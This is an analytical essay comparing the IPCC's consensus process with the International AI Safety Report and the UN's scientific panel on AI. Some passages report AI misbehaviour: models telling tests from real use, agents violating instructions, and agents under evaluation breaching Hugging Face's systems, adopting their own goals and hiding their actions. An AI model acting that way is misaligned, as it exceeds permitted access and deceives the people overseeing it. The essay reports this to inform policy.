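Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared past projections with what happened and concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate several effects of warming. For example, satellites had measured the sea rising at about 3.3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the central IPCC projection was about 2. Brysse and colleagues suggested that this caution came from the scientists themselves, who value restraint and scepticism so highly that they demand more evidence for dramatic claims than for undramatic ones.

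*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) examines how scientific assessments work from the inside, using acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet as cases. It describes a strong wish among assessment authors to speak with one voice, which can lead them to leave out whatever they can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded any future speeding up of the ice sheets' flow, because the authors didn't think they understood it well enough to give a figure. The summary mentioned the exclusion, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case.

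The two studies share several authors, so their findings aren't fully independent. They also focus on problems that turned out worse than expected, and a projection can be too low because scientists lacked knowledge as well as because they were cautious. Temperature projections don't show the same pattern. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) found that 10 of 17 older model projections matched the warming that followed, and that 14 did after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

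Errors have also exaggerated the danger. A 2007 chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim that came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. The same volume stated that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, a figure supplied by a Dutch government agency. The correct figure is 26 per cent. The agency later reviewed the volume's regional conclusions and found no error that undermined them, but it criticised the summaries for concentrating on harmful effects without making that choice clear.

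After these mistakes, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the world's science academies to review the panel. The InterAcademy Partnership called the partnership between scientists and government representatives the panel's "major strength".

In the documented cases, governments have mostly pushed for weaker or vaguer wording at approval, though some push the other way and nobody has counted all the changes. The errors in the chapters go in both directions, and most came from the scientists. There is good evidence that governments limit what the summary includes, but little that they change what the chapters conclude.

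### Agreement measured outside the IPCC

Delegates have no hand in ordinary journal articles, so researchers can look there for agreement that no approval session has touched.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2004), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". She judged that 75 per cent accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans were causing recent warming. The other 25 per cent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None disagreed. The main criticism is that she counted papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to reduce it, as implicit acceptance. A biologist who studies what heat does to fish has not tested what causes the heat. (The anthropologist Benny Peiser claimed to have found 34 dissenting abstracts in the same literature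 but later conceded that almost all of them were not.)

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) took a much larger sample in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011:

- 66.4 per cent took no position on the cause.
- 32.6 per cent endorsed human-caused warming.
- 0.7 per cent rejected it.
- 0.3 per cent were uncertain.

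The famous 97 per cent is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. Cook's team also asked the papers' own authors to rate them, and the authors' ratings of 2,142 papers gave the same figure.

The volunteers came from a website that campaigns against climate scepticism. The economist Richard Tol argued that their ratings were inconsistent and their sample unrepresentative, though he still thought the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 abstracts stated that humans had caused most of the warming. They are right that few abstracts say so outright, but this does not show disagreement, since most authors do not restate the basics of their field in 200 words.

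Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the exercise in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. They then searched the whole set for phrases typical of sceptical papers and found 28 sceptical papers. Their headline figure counts papers that take no position as part of the consensus, which is too generous, but the share is still above 99 per cent without them.

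A consensus is an agreement among people, but all three surveys count papers, so they give prolific authors extra weight and leave out doubters whose work journals reject. Still, there would have to be a great many unpublished doubters to turn 99 per cent into an even split.

### Whether the papers are independent of the regime

States pay for most climate research, so independence from the approval session is not independence from governments.

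Some of the papers also depend on the IPCC. A study of wheat yields in 2060, for example, will often take its expected warming from scenarios the panel has used. A survey may count that paper as an implicit endorsement, but the paper only repeats the panel's conclusion. A thousand such papers would add very little evidence about the cause of warming. Stronger evidence comes from the small fraction of studies that could have found a different cause.

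Those studies can usefully be compared with research whose sponsors wanted a different answer, as British industry did over acid rain. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined forecasts that the oil company's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The forecasts averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models, and 63 to 83 per cent of them proved accurate. This finding went against the company's interest, which was clear in advance, and its public statements in those years stressed doubt.

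The physicist Richard Muller doubted the official temperature records and started a project at Berkeley to check them. A foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, gave the project $150,000. Its results closely matched the existing records, and in 2012 Muller wrote that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

Governments also have conflicting interests. Russia and Saudi Arabia earn much of their income from oil and gas and would benefit from a credible rival explanation for global warming. Both have scientists and money, but neither has produced one that has convinced other researchers.

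### Losing the largest sponsor

According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal, the United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, more than four times the amount from the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. The United States gave nothing in 2025. In March that year it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended the contract for the support unit of the working group on cutting emissions.

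On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, which his administration called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the IPCC among them. The panel has no formal procedure for leaving, so in practice a country leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating experts or paying contributions.

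American scientists are still working on the IPCC's seventh assessment, although their government has left. The government nominated no authors, but the IPCC Bureau can choose people nominated by other organizations, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel.

Other governments have not followed. Representatives of 89 countries attended the October 2025 plenary in Lima (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), and representatives of 106 attended the one in Bangkok the following March. But according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), the head of UNEP warned in Bangkok that the panel had been spending more than it received for several years.

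The remaining governments have also not agreed on when to publish. Many want all three volumes out in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, want two of them published in 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options still under discussion when the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was suspended. All four schedule the physical science volume for April or May 2028, so the disagreement is about the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions.

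India and Saudi Arabia say that a compressed schedule would shut out developing countries, whose scientists and officials need more time. Hughes's figures on national reviews show this is a real problem. But Basu (2026) points out in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that the least developed countries and the small island states, which have the fewest officials to spare, want the earlier date. This suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation.

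In Addis Ababa governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Governments settled the 2027 budget on 4 December 2026, at about 10 million Swiss francs. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* quotes a French diplomatic source who said opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. The opponents gave up when China joined the other side. Governments put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" and said work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline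 talks* (2026).

None of the seventh assessment's main volumes is out, so nobody can yet compare findings from before and after the American departure. An earlier funding cut offers a partial test, because the first Trump administration reduced its contributions to the panel in 2017 and other countries gave more. The panel's 2021 report called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", its firmest wording so far, though the United States had resumed paying by then.

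In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five authors whom the energy secretary had selected. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the economic damage was smaller than most people believe. Two months later the National Academies, which earn much of their income from federal contracts, published a self-funded review that described the evidence of harm as "beyond scientific dispute". The government got a more agreeable report by choosing different authors, but the main body of experts did not change its view, even though its sponsor plainly wanted it to.

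The IPCC's next physical science volume will be a better test. If the panel's earlier conclusions depended on American sponsorship, the new ones should be weaker without it. The comparison will be imperfect because the United States also runs many of the satellites and ocean instruments that climate scientists rely on. If it shuts some of them down, the authors may report wider uncertainty simply because they have fewer measurements.

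## The bodies governments have created to assess AI

Two official bodies now review research on AI for governments, as the IPCC does for climate change. One grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the other in 2025. Governments have much less say over what these bodies publish than over what the IPCC publishes.

### What researchers thought beforehand

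In October 2023, a few weeks before the summit, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, so neither body could have influenced their answers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers were worried, but they disagreed widely about how large the danger was. Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

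Public statements made experts look more united than they were. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly disagreed. A petition lists the people who agree but doesn't record how many others saw it and declined to sign.

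Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also brought a smaller group of Western and Chinese scientists together in private near Oxford in October 2023, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Bengio now chairs the report that came out of the British summit, and the other three are among its senior advisers. This resembles the way Haas's epistemic communities gain influence. But the Oxford meeting did not cause the summit, because Britain had announced it months earlier.

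Later evidence of expert opinion is patchy. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AI as capable as people. AI has advanced so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to current opinion. In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. The signatories asked governments to make expert agreement a legal condition but did not say who would measure it.

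### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The UK government published an interim version in May 2024. The 96 experts who worked on the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They hoped their work would help the international community move towards greater consensus, so they meant to help create agreement as well as record it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published an update on capabilities that October, and the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February.

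Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal where Bengio works. Britain therefore pays at least for its own staff's work. The Crown owns the copyright.

More than 30 people write the text under Bengio's direction. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, the senior advisers, companies and campaign groups. The writers decide which comments to accept. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the panel. The nominees may give "technical feedback only". A Saudi nominee can argue against a sentence but, unlike a Saudi delegate to the IPCC, cannot block it.

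The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not among the 29 countries, and its government did not take up the chance to comment. Many of the writers work at American universities, though, and the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Governments had some influence over which questions the International AI Safety Report addressed. Their Bletchley declaration stressed the dangers of the most advanced systems, such as misuse and loss of control, but also recognised harms to privacy and fairness. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well. For 2026 the team consulted widely and narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The absence of copyright from the new edition therefore does not mean that experts have stopped worrying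 about it.

Bengio and colleagues treat several findings as established. AI systems had improved quickly, especially in mathematics and coding, but still failed at some simple tasks. Criminals and state-linked groups were using them in cyberattacks. Testing before release had become less reliable because models could more often tell a test from real use. Systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control, but they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

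Other questions remained open:

- Economists disagreed about jobs. Some expected new work to make up for the losses, while others thought widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages.
- Nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cybersecurity.
- Several companies could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It was hard to tell how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop such a person.
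- Progress to 2030 could stall, continue or speed up sharply. The OECD supplied four scenarios.

Only the first of these is described as a dispute between experts. On the others, experts may largely agree that the evidence is too thin. That is also a form of consensus, and it could be useful to a government that is hearing confident claims from both sides.

Under its disclaimer, however, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The number of contributors, more than 100, therefore does not show how many people hold each view. The writers also rarely state what share of experts holds each view, so a reader can learn that economists disagree but not whether they are evenly split.

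It also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, when coding agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The UN panel later cited a study which found that the length of such tasks had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would have at least doubled by July.

### The UN panel

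In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence. Each year they must produce a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add shorter briefs. The Assembly excluded military AI, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and any military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

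Negotiators disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be from governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that his bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of the technology industry, but Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

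Governments also did not specify the AI panel's working methods. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member countries sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting held a week before the panel's members took office, where diplomats and experts were still calling for clear rules on authorship, review and decisions.

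### Forty members and two votes against

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations record lists Paraguay and the United States against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the call for a vote.

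The American delegate told the Assembly that her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection of the panel's members was not transparent, as Inquirer Plus reported. Her first objection is odd because the panel cannot make rules. The second is stronger, because three UN offices screened the candidates and the Assembly voted on a finished list. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel.

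The panel's members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio therefore leads both international assessments of AI. At least three other members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel cites that report several times, including for its account of the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is available or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people read the same studies and one group cites the other.

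### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They plan to consult outside experts more widely for later reports. The Safety Report's writers had already put their draft through several rounds of outside review.

Ressa described the result as "the minimum we all agree on". She said that 40 people who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the text only a broad consensus and does not require every member to endorse every point. A claim may be missing only because the members could not settle it in six weeks. IPCC authors have left claims out for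 the same reason.

The members agreed that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and said that evidence of violations was accumulating. They also reported that the industry was concentrated. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, while private firms produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025.

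Experts agreed much less about the economy. Cautious forecasts have AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large collection of forecasts from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled amateur forecasters. The economists' median forecast for American productivity growth was about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI progressed rapidly.

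Most of the disagreement in that exercise was among people who assumed the same pace of AI progress but differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology. At the launch, Bengio said instead that economists typically reach different conclusions because they imagine different futures for AI. If he is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would bring economists closer together, but the exercise suggests they would still disagree even if everyone knew exactly what AI could do in 2030.

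The co-chairs also went further in public than the members did jointly. Ressa said in a United Nations (2026) press release that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high, while the members wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A newspaper that quotes Ressa is reporting one member's opinion, though readers may mistake it for the finding of 40 experts.

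Bengio and Ressa repeatedly told reporters that the panel makes no recommendations, which is only roughly true. The members wrote that the "most urgent governance shift" is to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content, not just the content. They called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and wrote that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. The statements about the platform and the fund suit the UN, which convened the panel and had a clear interest in both beforehand, so they deserve more suspicion than the measurements of computing power. They are also mild, and the members said the platform would complement existing forums.

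### How much governments control

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for shared evidence on advanced AI | The General Assembly asked in 2025 for a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military | Two UN bodies set it up in 1988 to assess research on climate change |
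| Membership | A chair and more than 30 writers, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | 40 experts whom the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | 195 governments, whose elected Bureau chooses the authors |
| Approval | The writers decide, and government nominees only comment | The members decide, and governments have no vote on the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole |
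| Funding | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila provide the secretariat | UN staff and voluntary contributions, so far from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Voluntary contributions, about 30 per cent of them over the years from the United States |
| Link to negotiations | None that is formal, though hosts present it at AI summits | The panel reports to a yearly UN dialogue that makes no binding rules | Its reports feed into talks under the UN climate convention |

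The UN panel is exempt from line-by-line approval, partly in reaction to the IPCC. At the launch, Bengio said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep the science separate from the policy discussion.

Governments kept the power to vote on who joins the panel, question its co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and change or end its mandate. UN officials are also more involved in the work than some governments intended. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on many agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

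### Geneva and after

Guterres had told governments at the launch, "do not wait". On 6 and 7 July the panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. According to a United Nations notice (2026), governments, companies, campaigners and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. The four themes were AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety and human rights.

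Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* that developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up. According to IISD, Guterres set out four priorities in Geneva: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The Assembly had designed the dialogue for discussion, so it ended without a treaty text or a vote on the panel's findings.

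*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties are a reason to check the findings, but they do not show which conclusions any bias would favor. An investor in an AI company might want the panel to conclude that the company's products are powerful, that they are safe, or that only large firms can be trusted with them. Some findings plainly do not suit the companies, such as the conclusion that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that their models are safe.

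The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its first full annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that dialogue will have to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which their predecessors in Geneva did not have to do. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also use that review to decide whether the panel continues.

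## Whether such bodies can build agreement on AI risk

Proponents of the three views of how science and treaties are related would give different advice to an official who wants governments to agree on the risks of AI. A follower of Haas would tell her to keep governments out until scientists have reached agreement on their own. Someone who thinks governments lead would tell her to find a group of willing states first, because a panel without their backing will produce reports but no rules. A proponent of co-production would suggest setting up shared measurements that give each government figures about its own country, as European states did for acid rain.

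### Letting scientists agree first

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), AI researchers writing before the UN panel existed made a proposal close to Haas's advice. They considered Bengio's report the best existing way of gathering evidence for policy, but thought nobody had a real way of developing consensus. They wanted NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to take on that job.

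A conference would be independent of governments but not of industry. Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that companies fund much AI research, and that this funding favours commercial uses over studies of AI's effects on society. Relying on one kind of sponsor makes agreement among researchers less trustworthy.

Governments might also wait a long time for scientists to agree. According to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio told a meeting in February 2026 that, perhaps unlike in climate science, "the scientists themselves don't always agree" about what to expect or how to interpret existing research. Governments paid to measure sulphur before most European experts agreed that it crosses borders, so insisting on an independent consensus first would have held back the work that produced agreement.

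The history better supports a narrower version of Haas's advice, which is to keep officials from writing the conclusions. The UN's AI panel already works this way.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument against waiting for agreement. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The paper argues that the alarm of many leading AI experts is enough to apply the principle, even though others disagree. Small island states argued similarly in the climate negotiations of the 1990s.

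Governments wrote the precautionary principle into the 1992 climate convention, but the United States still refused binding emissions cuts. The principle can justify acting while opinion is divided, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend or which AI systems it should restrict. States that doubt the danger will also deny that it is serious enough for the principle to apply.

### Finding willing governments first

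*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that failed for lack of political support. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts assessed the world's agricultural research. They recommended farming methods based on ecology and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues consider the work rigorous and blame the rejection on conflicting economic interests and entrenched policies.

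The UN's AI panel could meet the same fate, since the United States, which has most of the computing power, voted against appointing its members. The American government has responded to events, though. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The UN panel's July report probably had little to do with the framework.

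The timing resembles West Germany's change of position on acid rain after the alarm about its forests. But officials who finalise a framework within weeks of an incident had probably started on it earlier, so the break-ins may only have hurried them. The framework also can't be the basis for an international agreement yet, because other governments can't read it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. The administration has since declined to give key documents to a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

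Waiting for a coalition before creating a panel would still be a mistake. Most of the American agencies behind the IPCC opposed a climate treaty, yet Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, thought that taking part in the panel had made officials more willing to negotiate. The UN's AI panel is weaker in this respect because no ministry has to send anyone to argue over its drafts, so fewer officials will learn the subject that way. Governments gave the AI panel more independence than the IPCC has, which may have made it less able to persuade them.

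### Measuring together

The European monitoring programme, EMEP, told each government how much of the sulphur falling on its country came from abroad. Possible counterparts for AI include joint evaluations by government institutes, incident reports, and reports of who has how much computing power.

Governments have done the most work on joint evaluations. In 2024 several of them set up a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

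In a pilot exercise in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a model on two software platforms and looked at how differences in method affected the results. Members published lessons about testing "rather than the output of the testing itself". Australia's Department of Industry describes the next two exercises in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the other tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The published lists of participants name the other nine members but not the United States.

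In December 2025 the members changed the network's mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made membership easier for governments that dislike the word. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and keep results comparable.

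So far, governments have mostly agreed on how to test models, not on how dangerous any model is. Agreement on testing is still useful, as it was in EMEP, where Oslo and Moscow had to decide whether their calculations were comparable before anyone could use them together. But EMEP had members on both sides of the Iron Curtain, while the AI network doesn't include China. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), institutions in China produced 35 known AI models, compared with 59 from the United States.

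The United States is a member but has become more secretive. By June 2026 the administration had reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

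Countries can cooperate while keeping some information secret. The Soviet Union hid the locations of its emissions but reported a national total, and the treaty's modellers worked with that. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI institute has suggested a similar approach for AI. Evaluators would explain what they tested and how, but withhold test material that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Other governments could use the results but could not fully check them.

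The exercise on languages comes closest to giving each government its own data. If a minister learns that a model breaks its safety rules more often in her country's main language, she has a reason to act that a test in English would not give her. At the February meeting, Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the UN panel, made a similar point about evidence on how AI affects society. He said that "all of these stories are coming to us from the west" and asked what was happening in India.

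However, there is no accepted way to use an AI model's test results to estimate the harm it is likely to cause. EMEP's modellers, by contrast, could work out where sulphur would land because they knew roughly how it moves through air. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods, although the EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" ones. In 1975 American engineers estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures and assigning each a probability. That method works when people can list the ways a machine might fail, which Jackson and colleagues think nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

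Incident reports record harm directly. Suppose that Midland, the country in the acid rain example, records 200 serious AI incidents in a year, and that developers in Westland built the models involved in 150 of them. Strict rules for Midland's own developers would affect only the other 50, so its minister has a reason to negotiate with Westland. Unlike sulphur carried by the wind, a foreign product can be banned, so the comparison fits best where a ban would not help, such as when someone abroad uses a model to attack Midland's hospitals. Incident counts can also mislead, because a country that collects reports carefully will seem to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

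In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first short brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its members found that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage danger partly by reporting incidents.

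Everyone could discuss this case because it became public. The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to officials, but no international body receives reports from all countries. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a Chinese academic reading of the panel's work, calls for unified reporting channels, so the idea has some support outside the West. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common classification of AI risks, citing the scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to rate nuclear accidents. A common scale would let ministries in different countries compare their figures.

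Computing power is easier to count than incidents, because training an advanced model takes large data centres that are hard to hide. But the UN panel could only report on the largest clusters that are publicly known. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such reports show who could build a powerful model but, like a country's emissions total, they don't show who would be hurt.

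Incident reporting therefore looks like the best counterpart to pollution monitoring, though governments have made more progress on joint evaluations. As far as the public record shows, neither has yet led a reluctant government to accept limits on AI.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, proposed copying the IPCC. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023), they argued that politicians didn't understand AI well enough to regulate it and needed impartial, regular assessments of what it could do. They thought the IPCC avoided conflicts of interest because it does no research of its own and proposes no policies. They also hoped companies would come to trust the new body enough to report to it.

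Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version that month, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Two of its seven signatories, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies that the panel would assess. The signatories had a point about ignorance in government, but the advice to "learn first, regulate later" also suits AI companies.

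Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists rather than diplomats to run the body they proposed. This would have made it more like the ozone panels than the IPCC, where diplomats approve the summaries. Governments at Bletchley Park soon adopted a version of the idea when they commissioned the report that Bengio chairs. But the first edition relied on published sources and had no way to use confidential company data, so it did not give companies a new body to report to.

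In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier compared an IPCC for AI with a "CERN for AI", a single international laboratory like the one CERN runs for particle physics. Frazier thought the IPCC model more feasible because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) made the most thorough proposal. It argued that no single organisation could do everything governments wanted. Involving many countries slows the work, and a scope wide enough to interest them all gives them more to disagree about. The paper therefore recommended two bodies. The UN would run one modelled on the IPCC, with governments deeply involved over a cycle of several years, because the process of reaching agreement is politically valuable in itself. Independent scientists would lead the other, which would report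 every year on the most advanced systems.

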